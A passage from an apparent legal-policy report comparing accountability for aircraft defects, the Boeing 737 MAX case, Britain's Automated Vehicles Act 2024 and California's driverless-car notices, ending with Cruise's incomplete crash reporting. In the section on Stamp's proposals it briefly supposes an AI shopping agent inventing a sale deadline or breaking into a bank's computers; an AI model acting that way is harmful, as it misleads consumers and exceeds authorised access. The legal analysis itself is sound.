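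The airline must then get the work done. The division of labour is the same in the United States, where the certificate holder develops the correction and builds it into new aircraft, while owners and operators must comply with the directive, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*. Under the eCFR's *Subpart D—Changes to Type Certificates*, if the FAA finds that a design change is necessary and asks for one, the holder must submit it for approval and then make the details available to all operators. If there is no unsafe condition but a change would make the aircraft safer, the holder *may* submit it.

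Regulators rarely insist that every affected aircraft stop flying until the work is finished. EASA's guidance treats the loss of air services as a drawback to weigh, and suggests a way to limit the extra risk. For large aeroplanes, it starts from a target of no more than one catastrophe from airworthiness causes per ten million flight hours. An aircraft that spent 10% of its life at ten times the normal risk would average nearly twice the normal risk over its whole life (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9). The guidance suggests that an increase of about a third would be more acceptable.

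At ten times the normal risk, an aircraft would use up that allowance in about 3.7% of its life, because 0.037 × 9 is roughly a third. For an aircraft built to fly 60,000 hours, that is about 2,200 hours, or well under a year for a busy airliner. The allowance also has to cover every other defect the aircraft develops, so the flap bracket should use only part of it. This calculation is helpful only if the estimate of the danger is about right.

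### One company for each function

Aviation law makes a different entity accountable for each function, so the type certificate holder does not answer for everything that happens to an aircraft.

| Function | Who answers for it | Main duty when a defect appears |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Type certificate holder | Investigate, report to the regulator and design the correction |
| Manufacture | Approved production organisation | Tell the design holder about aircraft or parts that left the factory different from the approved design |
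| Operation | Airline | Keep each aircraft airworthy and comply with directives on time |
| Maintenance | Approved maintenance organisation | Do the work properly and report dangerous defects |

One company may have several of these roles. Boeing designs and builds the 737, and some airlines maintain their own aircraft. A holder can license another company to build its design, and in the EU it can contract out its own duties if it can show that the agreement ensures the other party will perform them properly. Airlines can delegate too. The maintenance rules EASA publishes let airlines in one business group share an organisation that manages the airworthiness of all their aircraft, and an airline without its own approval to do repairs must contract with a company that has one.

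The system depends on information crossing these boundaries. In Britain, which kept the European structure after leaving the EU, the UK CAA's *M.A.202 Occurrence reporting* requires whoever is responsible for an aircraft to report a dangerous condition to both the regulator and the organisation responsible for the design. The holder in Hamburg can therefore learn of a crack in an aircraft it sold fifteen years ago and has not seen since.

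The boundaries also let companies blame one another, since the crack might come from a weak design, a bad batch of metal or a careless mechanic. American rules excuse a holder from reporting a failure that it attributes to improper maintenance or use, which gives it some incentive to blame those causes. EASA's guidance calls for more scrutiny of this explanation. If a pilot or mechanic makes a mistake, investigators should ask whether the design made the mistake easy, whether the manual was clear and whether the same thing has happened before.

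### The accountable manager

Aviation regulators also require a named person inside each approved organisation. European rules call this person the accountable manager, who must have the authority to get the work paid for and done to the required standard. The American equivalent is the accountable executive. Both are nominated individuals, like the qualified person in a drug company. But they hold the role because of their authority and may have little technical knowledge, whereas the qualified person is a specialist who needs enough authority to influence the company.

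In the United States, the eCFR's *Part 5—Safety Management Systems* defines the accountable executive as the person who has the final say over the operations that the company's certificate allows, controls the money and staff, and retains ultimate responsibility for safety performance. A head of safety who has to ask someone else for a budget would not qualify. The executive must sign the safety policy, review the company's performance, direct action when it is poor, and appoint managers to do the detailed work and report back regularly.

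A safety management system is a company's set of procedures for finding hazards, judging their risk and checking whether its precautions work. American airlines have needed one for years. In 2024 the FAA extended the requirement to companies that build aircraft under their own or a licensed type certificate, and to certificate holders that license their designs to others, as it explains in *Safety Management Systems*. Existing manufacturers have until 28 May 2027 to put their systems into operation. A certificate holder that only supports an old design no longer in production seems to fall outside the requirement, though its aircraft may well need the most attention.

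The new rules make it harder for a reluctant manager to hold back news of a hazard. Each company must have a confidential system through which employees can report hazards without fear of reprisal, and a company that both designs and builds an aircraft must send the FAA a summary of those reports every six months. A company that finds a hazard must also warn any other organisation that it believes could address the hazard. Congress ordered the FAA to write rules of this kind for manufacturers in December 2020, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX.

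### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is a new version of an aircraft that the FAA first approved in 1967. A certificate holder needs a new type certificate only if it changes the design so much that the FAA must investigate almost all of it again. Otherwise it can amend the old certificate, and parts unaffected by the changes may meet older standards. The FAA approved the first MAX in March 2017 under an amended certificate.

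The MAX's larger engines changed its handling, and Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. It relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. An alert was supposed to warn the pilots when the two sensors' readings differed.

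Later in 2017, Boeing engineers discovered that the alert worked only on aircraft whose buyers had paid for an optional display. Boeing decided that this was not a safety problem and planned to correct it in a software update due in 2020. Boeing did not tell the FAA for more than a year. The FAA later concluded that no rule had required the alert, but that it had to work on every aircraft once it was part of the approved design.

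The 24-hour rule did not force Boeing to report the fault. A missing alert does not clearly match any of the thirteen occurrences on the American list, and the time limit would have started only if Boeing had determined that it did. Boeing said in 2019 that its senior leaders had not known about the fault until after the first crash. An accountable executive is supposed to know about such faults, although one told only that engineers had found a minor software error might have made the same decision.

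On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused MCAS, an automated flight-control system, to push the nose down repeatedly. The pilots had never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of their manual.

The FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive on 7 November. It gave airlines three days to add a procedure to the flight manual, telling pilots how to recognise the problem and cut power to the motor that was pushing the nose down. The directive did not mention MCAS or require any change to the aircraft. Boeing began work on new software.

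In December, FAA staff estimated that if Boeing never corrected the fault, it would cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or roughly one every three years. A U.S. House committee made the estimate public a year later.

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. A sensor had failed again. The pilots cut the power to the motor, as the new procedure required, but they could not turn the manual wheel meant to replace it, and they apparently switched the power back on. China grounded the MAX on 11 March, EASA on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March.

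The American grounding lasted 20 months. In November 2020 the FAA issued another directive, which let airlines fly the MAX again once they had installed Boeing's new software and made several other changes. MCAS now compares both sensors, and the alert works on every aircraft.

### Disclosure, delegation and judgement

In *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), a case brought by victims' families, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit attributed the crashes to "pilots' unfamiliarity" with Boeing's changes to MCAS. That is true, but it omits the decision to let one sensor control the system and doesn't explain why the FAA approved the design or let the MAX keep flying after the first crash.

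The criminal case against Boeing was based on its failure to disclose changes to MCAS. In 2016 the company had extended the system to work at low speeds and to move the tail about four times as far each time it acted. Prosecutors alleged that two Boeing employees intentionally misled the FAA about these changes. The FAA officials who set pilot training requirements did not know about them and agreed to leave MCAS out of the requirements. Boeing admitted responsibility in 2021. In 2022 a Texas jury acquitted one of the two employees, former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner. Prosecutors never charged the other.

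Delegation was a separate weakness. The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to check compliance on its behalf. They understand the aircraft better than any outsider could, but the manufacturer pays their salaries. An international panel of regulators concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, and been too little involved, to assess independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. That would have been dangerous even if every Boeing employee had been candid, because nobody at the FAA could question the company's assumptions about how quickly a pilot would react.

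Neither problem explains the FAA's decision to let the MAX fly through the winter of 2018. By December it knew about MCAS, had its own estimate of 15 crashes, and could have grounded the fleet. Instead it relied on pilots to handle the fault for a few months while Boeing finished the software. This was not absurd on the FAA's own figures, because if the fault would cause one crash every three years, the chance of one in any given five months was about 13%, and lower still while the fleet was small. But the Lion Air crash came less than 18 months after the MAX entered service, which was already a reason to suspect that the estimate was too low.

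Boeing held the type certificate throughout, and the FAA always knew which company to contact. A better reporting rule might have revealed the faulty alert in 2017, and closer checking might have caught the reliance on one sensor before the aircraft carried passengers. But the problem in December 2018 was that no regulator was willing to disrupt hundreds of flights a day because of one accident.

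### The penalties

The grounding was by far the largest sanction, although the FAA imposed it for safety and not as a punishment. In January 2020, while the grounding was still in effect, Boeing estimated its cost at more than $18 billion. The criminal penalty a year later was $243.6 million.

That penalty was part of a deferred prosecution agreement of 7 January 2021. Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and agreed to drop the case after three years if Boeing complied with the agreement. Boeing also agreed to pay $1.77 billion to its airline customers and $500 million to the families of the dead, bringing the total to about $2.5 billion.

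On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Investigators found that four bolts were missing. The fault was in manufacture, not design, and the FAA responded by limiting how many 737s Boeing could build each month. A lawyer for the crash victims' families, writing in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, argued that the accident showed Boeing had failed to keep its safety promises under the agreement.

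On 14 May 2024 the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up and enforce a programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty that July, but the judge rejected the plea deal in December, according to the chronology in the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. In May 2025 the department signed a non-prosecution agreement, under which it would drop the charge.

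Only about $244 million of the $1.1 billion that the appeals court described as fines was a new fine. The sum also includes compensation for families and Boeing's spending on its own safety and quality work, as Fortune (2025) reported. Boeing may choose its own compliance consultant and does not have to accept an independent monitor, which is generous given that it had just broken its previous agreement by failing to police itself.

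Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the case on 6 November 2025. He said that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" for passenger safety, but that he had no authority to reject it (Insurance Journal, 2026). The Fifth Circuit rejected the families' challenge on 31 March 2026 and had refused to rehear it by 26 May (Curley, 2026). Boeing remains safe from prosecution as long as it complies with the 2025 agreement (ch-aviation, 2026).

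The lead petitioner, Naoise Connolly Ryan, had more success in civil court. Her husband Mick, a United Nations engineer, died on the Ethiopian Airlines flight. In August 2026 she heard Boeing accept full responsibility for the crash in open court (Finn, 2026, *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*). The jury awarded the family $29 million (Law360, *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*).

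None of these penalties took away Boeing's type certificate. Revoking it would have punished every airline that had bought a 737 and left the regulator without a company to design the repairs.

### Aircraft without a holder

Holders can sell their certificates. An American holder only has to notify the FAA beforehand, giving the buyer's name and address and the expected date. The EU allows a transfer only to someone who has shown they can carry out the holder's duties. This is a better safeguard than the one for medicines, where the European Medicines Agency mostly checks the paperwork for a transfer.

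If a holder goes bankrupt and nobody buys the certificate, the aircraft become what EASA calls orphans. A European type certificate stays valid only while its holder complies with the rules, and a dissolved company cannot investigate defects such as a cracked bracket. EASA can respond by writing specific airworthiness specifications for the design. National authorities can then issue each aircraft a restricted certificate of airworthiness, which may let its owner keep flying within limits the authority sets. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/100* (2026) revised the procedure but kept this option.

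A holder can also stop supporting an aircraft. The last airworthy Vulcan, a British Cold War bomber that a charity flew at air shows, never had a civil type certificate and depended on three engineering companies to vouch for its safety. They withdrew their support in 2015. The aircraft still worked, but it could not legally fly without them and made its last flight that October.

In the United States, a type certificate lasts until the holder surrenders it, the FAA suspends or revokes it, or the FAA sets an end date. If the holder collapses, the certificate does not end automatically, so owners can usually keep flying. The FAA can still issue a directive about a dangerous part, and owners must obey it, but the holder is no longer there to design a replacement. Owners may have to keep inspecting the old part, or pay an engineer to design a new one that the FAA will approve.

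American law makes it a little easier to maintain an aircraft when the owner of its type certificate cannot be found. If the certificate has been inactive for at least three years and the FAA cannot trace its owner or the owner's heirs, the agency may release the engineering data it holds to someone who wants to keep an aircraft airworthy, provided that this would improve safety. The recipient does not take on the old holder's duty to collect reports of failures and warn other aircraft owners.

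## Britain's self-driving law: the authorised self-driving entity

A manufacturer normally answers for a car's design, and the driver answers for how it is driven. Because a self-driving car has no human driver to hold responsible, Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes a company answerable for the driving as well as the design. If software drives a car through a red light, the government can order the company to correct the software, fine it, or stop the cars from driving themselves. It can do so even if nobody was hurt and nobody at the company was careless.

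A self-driving car fits the definition of an AI agent because nobody approves each turn of the wheel. The Automated Vehicles Act probably comes closer than any other statute to naming an accountable entity for an agent's rule breaches. It became law on 20 May 2024 and covers Great Britain, but the government has not yet used its central provisions.

### From Australia to Westminster

Australian regulators have been developing a similar idea since 2016, according to Helen Stamp's *A Model of Proactive Regulation for Autonomous Digital Systems* (2025). Under their proposal, a company would have to be certified as an "automated driving system entity" for its self-driving cars. It would need a corporate presence in Australia, so that regulators could enforce the law against it, and would have to keep its vehicles safe "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Australian government hoped to pass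 the law by 2026 but was still drafting it when Stamp wrote.

The Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart reviewed the law on self-driving vehicles for four years. They held more than 350 meetings and, in January 2022, made 75 recommendations, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024). The commissions used the Australian name during their consultation, but their final report changed it to "authorised self-driving entity", which the Act kept.

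Some companies wanted a lighter scheme. Stamp reports that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, wanted each developer to choose its own safety methods and document how it applied them. Edge Case Research, a safety company, thought regulators should check that a manufacturer had a coherent account of safety without dictating its content. The commissions decided that the regulator should set the standard and that a senior person at the company should sign the safety case.

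The British scheme also treats a single breach more strictly than the Australian one. If a car ran a red light, the British government could act on that alone, whereas in Australia the breach would prompt an inquiry into whether the company had done what was reasonably practicable.

### Designating the company

The vehicle must first pass a test. Under section 1, it passes if one of its features can drive it "safely and legally" while no person controls it or watches the road ready to intervene. "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking a traffic rule. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, which the transport secretary must judge with particular regard to a published statement of safety principles. The principles must be written with the aim of making the cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A feature can pass for only some conditions, such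 as motorways in daylight.

Section 6 requires the transport secretary to make rules ensuring that every authorised vehicle has a designated self-driving entity "at all times". The entity will usually be the manufacturer or software developer that applied for the authorisation. It must be of good repute and good financial standing, and competent to keep the vehicle up to the standard of the original test.

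Under section 10, a car's authorisation takes effect only when the transport secretary enters it in a public register, which must name the entity responsible for the car. The government must also hold a current postal and electronic address for that company. The public register meets the stronger reading of the British principle of 2022, because anyone can look up the company before something goes wrong.

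### "Were an individual in control of it"

Under section 44, which contains the rule of attribution, a vehicle commits a traffic infraction if, with an authorised self-driving feature switched on, it "does anything that would, were an individual in control of it", amount to an offence by that individual or make someone liable to a penalty charge under road traffic law. The regulator asks whether a human driver would have broken the law and, if so, takes the matter up with the company on the register.

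The car does not become a legal person. It has no duties and nobody can prosecute it, so "commits" only labels an event that lets the government act against someone else. The company does not commit the traffic offence either. If the car runs a red light, the company can lose money or its authorisation, but it does not get a criminal record.

Some offences depend on what a driver knew or intended, and an imaginary driver has no thoughts. The Act therefore requires the regulator to assume that "nothing can be proved about the mental state of the notional individual". Speeding and running a red light still count, because a driver can commit either offence without meaning to. Careless driving should count too, since it depends on how a competent driver would have behaved. If a car swerved into a pedestrian, the transport secretary could treat that as careless driving but not as attempted murder.

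A "user-in-charge" is a person in the driving seat who could take the controls but has left the driving to the software. They are immune from prosecution for the way the car drives, but must stay awake and are still responsible for matters such as insurance and children's seat belts. If the car asks the user-in-charge to take over, the immunity normally ends when the time allowed for responding runs out.

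### What the government can do after an infraction

| Measure | Effect on the company |
|---|---|
| Compliance notice (section 34) | It must take steps to make similar infractions less likely across all the authorised vehicles it answers for |
| Redress notice (section 35) | It must put right or compensate for loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance to road users |
| Monetary penalty (section 36) | It must pay a fine, up to a maximum that regulations will set and may link to turnover |
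| Variation, suspension or withdrawal (section 8) | Its vehicles can drive themselves only under new conditions, or not at all |

A compliance notice is an order to take corrective action. It can be issued even when a breach harms nobody, which fills a gap left by civil liability. When someone is harmed, insurers will pay most of the compensation under a separate 2018 law, with redress notices as a supplement, according to the law firm CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

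The transport secretary must normally warn the company, give reasons and consider its reply before using any of these powers. In an emergency, Schedule 1 to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* allows the transport secretary to suspend an authorisation before discussing it with the company. The transport secretary can also suspend one on suspicion alone, while officials find out whether an infraction occurred.

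The company can appeal to a tribunal. It can argue that the infraction never happened or that the response to it was unreasonable, but taking every possible care is not in itself a defence. If the engineering was good, the tribunal might reduce a fine or lift a suspension as excessive.

A large fleet will occasionally break a rule even if every car passes the test for an acceptably low risk. But a single infraction is a legal ground for suspending the whole fleet's authorisation. The transport secretary, who is a politician as well as a regulator, judges whether an infraction warrants suspension.

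### The operator and the red light

A driverless taxi has no user-in-charge, so the Act provides for a second accountable body, the licensed operator. It has general responsibility for detecting and dealing with problems during a journey. The Department for Transport compares the role to that of a bus company, which must know where its vehicles are, maintain them and insure them. One company can be both operator and self-driving entity, or two companies can split the roles, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) explains.

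Suppose that in 2029 a software company is the authorised self-driving entity for a fleet of driverless taxis in Leeds, and a local taxi firm holds the operator's licence. One of the taxis crosses a junction two seconds after the light has turned red. A cyclist brakes hard, falls off and cracks a phone screen.

Investigators find that the low sun shone into the camera and the software misread the light. A human driver dazzled by the same sun would have committed an offence, so this is a traffic infraction. The transport secretary tells the Coventry company what action the government intends to take, considers its reply, and then issues a compliance notice. The company must correct the software in every taxi by 31 January, and until then it must keep the taxis away from that junction in the late afternoon. It must also pay the cyclist £180 for the phone under a redress notice and a fine under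 a penalty notice. The Leeds firm has kept to its licence and receives no notice.

Suppose instead that mud covered the camera. The Leeds firm's licence required it to clean the cameras every morning, and it had not cleaned them for nine days. If this failure "wholly caused" the infraction, the transport secretary cannot send the Coventry company any of the three notices for it, and must pursue the Leeds firm for breaking the licensing rules. If the transport secretary sends one anyway, the Coventry company can appeal on the ground that the operator was entirely at fault.

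The word "wholly" makes this a narrow exception. If the software should have noticed that its camera was blocked and pulled over, the mud was only part of the cause, and both companies can receive notices. If a vandal had sprayed paint on the lens, the operator would not have broken any rule, so the Coventry company would again be answerable. The British Act keeps the self-driving entity answerable unless the fault lies wholly with the licensed operator, whereas under California's AB 316 the companies behind an AI system can still try to shift fault onto one another.

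The exception does not apply to section 8. Even if the Leeds firm was entirely to blame, the infraction is a ground for suspending the Coventry company's authorisation, and the company would have to argue that suspension was unreasonable. This is harsh on the Coventry company but sensible for safety, because taxis with muddy cameras are dangerous no matter who should have cleaned them.

### False or missing safety information

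A traffic camera can record a self-driving taxi running a red light, but probably only the company knows how often its software nearly ran one. Sections 24 to 27 therefore make it a crime for a self-driving entity or operator to give the government false or misleading safety information, or to withhold safety information it had to provide. The offences cover information that would affect a reasonable observer's view of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. The company has a defence if it proves it took all reasonable precautions.

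The maximum sentence is five years in prison. It rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a higher risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. A senior manager who agrees to the company's offence, or knowingly lets it happen, is also guilty and can be imprisoned.

The Act also provides for a nominated individual, who must consent to the role and is responsible for the information the company gives the government. If the company commits an information offence, the nominated individual commits it too, unless they prove that they took all reasonable precautions to prevent it. The company's efforts don't count in the individual's favour. A careless nominated individual could therefore be convicted even if the company escaped conviction because it had good procedures.

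The nominated individual has a narrower role than an airline's accountable executive, who answers for safety performance and controls the budget. The nominated individual answers for the truth of what the company tells the government and is not personally liable under these sections for how the cars drive. The Department for Transport describes the appointment as compulsory, but section 15 only allows the government to require one.

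Under the British Act, a company that keeps quiet about a fault, as Boeing did about its faulty alert, commits an offence only if a regulation or formal notice required it to disclose the fault. Whether these offences would apply to such a company therefore depends on reporting rules that the government has yet to settle.

The Act also addresses the problem that took Roche to court, whether a company can be frank with inspectors who may later help to punish it. The government can compel employees to answer questions, and lying in reply is a crime. Prosecutors generally cannot use a person's compelled answers against that person, except in cases about false or withheld information, so an engineer can speak fairly freely. But the government may still use those answers when deciding whether to fine the company, which gives the company a reason to prefer that its engineers not be frank.

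The government must set up its own arrangements to identify incidents, so it does not have to rely on the company alone to learn of breaches. It can require the police and local councils to report incidents, and it must publish a yearly assessment of how authorised vehicles perform. These arrangements should work better than the voluntary reporting of drug reactions, because driving offences such as running a red light usually happen in public.

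### If the company disappears

If the Coventry company goes bankrupt, nobody may be left to receive a notice. In that case, Schedule 1 allows the transport secretary to suspend or withdraw the authorisation without following the usual procedure. The decision takes effect when the government publishes it, or on a later date the government sets. A company that still exists can appeal on the ground that the government wrongly treated it as defunct. If a company has only given up the role, it is still responsible for infractions that occurred during its time in the role.

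When an authorised self-driving entity is defunct, the British procedure provides only for switching the self-driving off. A car with a steering wheel can then be driven as an ordinary car, but a taxi built without one is useless until another company takes over the software. Aviation regulators can instead issue restricted certificates that let owners keep flying aircraft whose certificate holder has collapsed.

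Someone also has to switch the feature off after a suspension. The Department for Transport suggests that the company might do this remotely, but a bankrupt company may have no staff to send the command. A motorist who could not reasonably have known of the suspension keeps the immunity of a user-in-charge. So for a while, the motorist could be immune for what the car does while the company that should answer for it no longer exists.

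### Stamp's case for wider use

Stamp argues that the British approach would suit other autonomous systems, such as surgical robots. In her general model, an authorised company answers for the system while it acts autonomously, and the user is immune until a clear handover, after which the user is responsible. An independent agency would investigate accidents. Stamp's main concern is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Technology companies know far more about their products than officials do, but a company that must prove its product safe before selling it has a commercial reason to share that knowledge.

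Stamp applies the argument to a death in Arizona. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian. Prosecutors charged Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the driving seat, with negligent homicide but did not charge Uber. Vasquez later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Stamp argues that under a law like Britain's, Vasquez would have been immune because the car had not signalled for the operator to take over, and Uber would have had to disclose the flaws in its system or risk prosecution for hiding them.

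The Act probably would not have protected Vasquez. Vasquez's job was to watch the road and intervene, and under section 1 a car is not travelling autonomously if somebody is monitoring it in order to intervene. Uber could have run such a test in Britain without an authorisation, as companies now do in London, and Vasquez would still have been the driver in law. The Act protects people whom the government has told they can stop watching, so it does little for those whom a company pays to watch a system that is not ready.

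Stamp's analysis excludes vehicles with no user-in-charge, but these are the better comparison for most AI agents. A shopping agent, for example, has no human ready to take over. The agent builder resembles the software company in Coventry, and the retailer that deploys the agent resembles the taxi firm in Leeds. A law for agents would therefore need the second body that the Act provides for.

A similar law for AI agents would also need a standard to test them against. Britain had a driving test and a Highway Code, the official guide to the rules of the road, long before it had self-driving cars. Officials can compare the software with a careful and competent driver, and a photograph can show that a car crossed on red. Most software agents have neither a comparable benchmark nor such simple evidence of a violation. A shopping agent may have to obey consumer, privacy and payment laws in thirty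 countries, and lawyers could argue for weeks about whether one of its sales messages was misleading.

This difficulty is smaller for agents with narrow jobs. The Act allows the government to authorise a car for motorways only, and a regulator could similarly test an agent that pays refunds of up to £50 for one shop. Testing an agent that does whatever its user asks would be much harder. Stamp accepts some limits of this kind. She first suggests that the model could extend to autonomous weapons, but concludes that it works best under national law, where regulators can easily identify the parties, and that it cannot yet handle weapons or ships governed by international law.

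The attribution rule should transfer more easily than the test. If an agent invents a deadline for a sale, a regulator can ask whether a shop assistant who did the same would have broken consumer law. But Parliament could not simply copy section 44. A driver can commit many traffic offences unknowingly, while fraud requires dishonesty and the basic British hacking offence requires the hacker to know the access is unauthorised. If the regulator had to assume it could prove nothing about the imaginary person's mental state, an agent could break into a bank's computers without meeting the test for that offence. A law for agents would need a different assumption, perhaps that the imaginary person knew everything in the agent's instructions and records.

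### London in autumn 2026

The government cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until both Houses of Parliament have approved the statement of safety principles. In January 2026 the Department for Transport was still asking for evidence on how to approve and authorise vehicles, as Gardner explained in *The UK's roadmap for getting automated vehicles on the road* (2026). By September it was consulting on a draft statement, which the trade association ITS UK supported in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). At that point no company could yet be an authorised self-driving entity, and no car could commit a traffic infraction as the Act defines it.

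Since 15 May 2026, companies have been able to apply under Part 5 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* for permits to carry passengers in automated vehicles, with or without a safety driver. The government grants the permits, but a service in London also needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. The government can fine a company that breaks its permit conditions. Those conditions could presumably include obeying traffic law, but the infraction rule in section 44 applies only to authorised vehicles, so a driverless taxi could start carrying passengers before that rule covers it.

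Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September, but not under the new permits. Transport for London had licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, according to Popa's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026). Each car has a licensed driver who must be ready to intervene and who is legally responsible throughout the journey, even while the software is driving. At the time, no operator had completed even the first stage of the permit process in London.

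In October the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) confirmed that no fully driverless passenger service had started in the city, although several companies hoped to launch one by the end of the year. Transport for London had promised guidance on how it would decide whether to give consent, but had not given a publication date. The journalist Christian Wolmar, a self-declared sceptic, wrote in *London is the big test for driverless cars* (2026) that a couple of dozen cars were being tested with safety drivers.

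The Act's main ideas therefore remain untested. No tribunal has decided what "wholly caused" means, and no company has had to show that its finances are good enough. It is unclear whether a transport secretary would suspend a popular taxi service for running a few red lights without hurting anyone. The FAA had the power to ground the 737 MAX after its first crash but did not.

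## California: citing the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule

Driverless taxis were already carrying paying passengers in California before Britain passed its Act, and some have broken traffic rules. Early on 27 September 2025, police looking for drunk drivers in San Bruno, near San Francisco, saw a car make an illegal U-turn. They pulled it over and found nobody in the driving seat. The car was a taxi run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The officers didn't write a ticket because their "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'" (Carrier Management, 2025). They told Waymo about the "glitch" and said they hoped it would reprogram the car. Waymo replied that it was looking into the matter (Sweeney, 2025, *Cops see illegal U-turn 'right in front of them'*).

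The officers knew which company to call, but California police could ticket only a human driver for a moving violation, such as speeding or an illegal turn, as a San Bruno sergeant explained in Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn*. The rule normally makes sense because it punishes the person who made the turn rather than the car's owner. A ticket is also a summons to court, and a conviction puts points on the driver's licence, which Waymo does not have.

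California created a new document for police to send to the company. It could instead have changed who counts as the driver, as Texas did in 2017 when it made the owner of an automated driving system the operator under traffic law, even if nobody is in the car.

### The notice of noncompliance

Police officers use a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance to record an alleged traffic violation by a car that was driving itself. The notice lists the rule, date, time, place and number plate. The state legislature created it in 2024 through Assembly Bill 1777, after San Francisco's public safety officials raised concerns about driverless cars.

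The law took effect on 1 January 2025, but its section on notices could not operate until the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) wrote regulations, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*. The San Bruno stop came during that gap. The DMV adopted its regulations on 28 April 2026, and police have been able to issue notices since 1 July, under California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a legislative briefing, gives the start date as 1 January 2026, which conflicts with the regulation.

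The notice goes to the manufacturer of the driving technology. For the San Bruno taxi, that would be Waymo, not Jaguar, which built the car. "The manufacturer is the entity responsible for correcting the behavior," a DMV spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, said in *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*. The DMV already has the company's details, because a manufacturer needs a permit before the public can use its cars. To get one, it must show that it can pay damages after a crash. It must also certify that its system is designed to obey state and local traffic law, except when breaking a rule would make people safer.

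If a Waymo car made the same U-turn today, the officer could tell a remote Waymo employee that a notice was coming and leave it with the car's registration papers. Waymo would then have 72 hours from receipt to send the notice to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer asked for priority review because the driving seemed dangerous. If an officer sees a violation but doesn't stop the car, the police must send copies of the notice to the company and the DMV within 72 hours.

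After a traffic stop, the DMV may depend on the company to forward the notice accusing it of a violation. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) warns that a company that fails to do so risks its permit, but the DMV would first have to find out that the officer had issued a notice. It is also unclear whether a company "receives" a notice when the officer leaves it in an empty car or when an employee finds it there. Requiring police to send the DMV a copy of every notice would solve both problems with very little extra work.

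| | Ticket to a human driver | Notice of noncompliance |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The driver | The manufacturer |
| Penalty | A fine | None specified |
| Repeated violations | Suspension of the licence after a certain number | The DMV decides whether to restrict or suspend the permit |
| Who can change their driving | One person | The company, across its fleet |

A notice does not create a presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company can dispute what happened. In Britain, by contrast, a single infraction can lead to a fine. The California State Assembly found it unclear what, if anything, the DMV would do after receiving a notice. The DMV does not appear to have published how many notices police have issued since July.

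### What the department can do with a notice

The DMV can ask the company for the car's video and sensor data. It can also demand a list of every similar incident, the software version involved and the steps taken to prevent a repeat. This information is more useful than a ticket because the officer in San Bruno saw only one U-turn, and Waymo could search its records for others.

The DMV can then restrict the permit by limiting the number of cars, the roads they use and their hours, or by requiring a human on board. Under the old regulations it could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it had acted against just two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise. In August 2023, after Cruise's taxis had blocked emergency vehicles and one had collided with a fire engine, the DMV persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet because it could not order a reduction.

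If the DMV finds an imminent hazard, a restriction can take effect immediately. The company can request a hearing within five days, and the DMV must hold one within 21 days of the request. To have the restriction lifted, the company must submit data describing how it has dealt with the problem.

These powers do not depend on a notice. The DMV can also act on a crash report, a complaint or a video posted online.

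### What Cruise left out

The Cruise case tested whether a company would fully report its own car's conduct. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which hit her and stopped. The taxi then started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, the video Cruise showed them ended at the first stop, and the department learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise maintained it had played the whole video. A law firm Cruise hired to investigate found that connection problems had probably interfered with the video and that Cruise's staff had not mentioned the dragging aloud. More than 100 employees already knew about it.

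Whoever is right about the video, Cruise should have told officials plainly that one of its taxis had driven on with a person underneath it, because they needed to know this to decide whether the taxis were safe. Cruise also omitted the dragging from its written report to the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The financial penalties came in 2024:

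| Authority | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| US Justice Department | $500,000 | A false report intended to influence a federal investigation |

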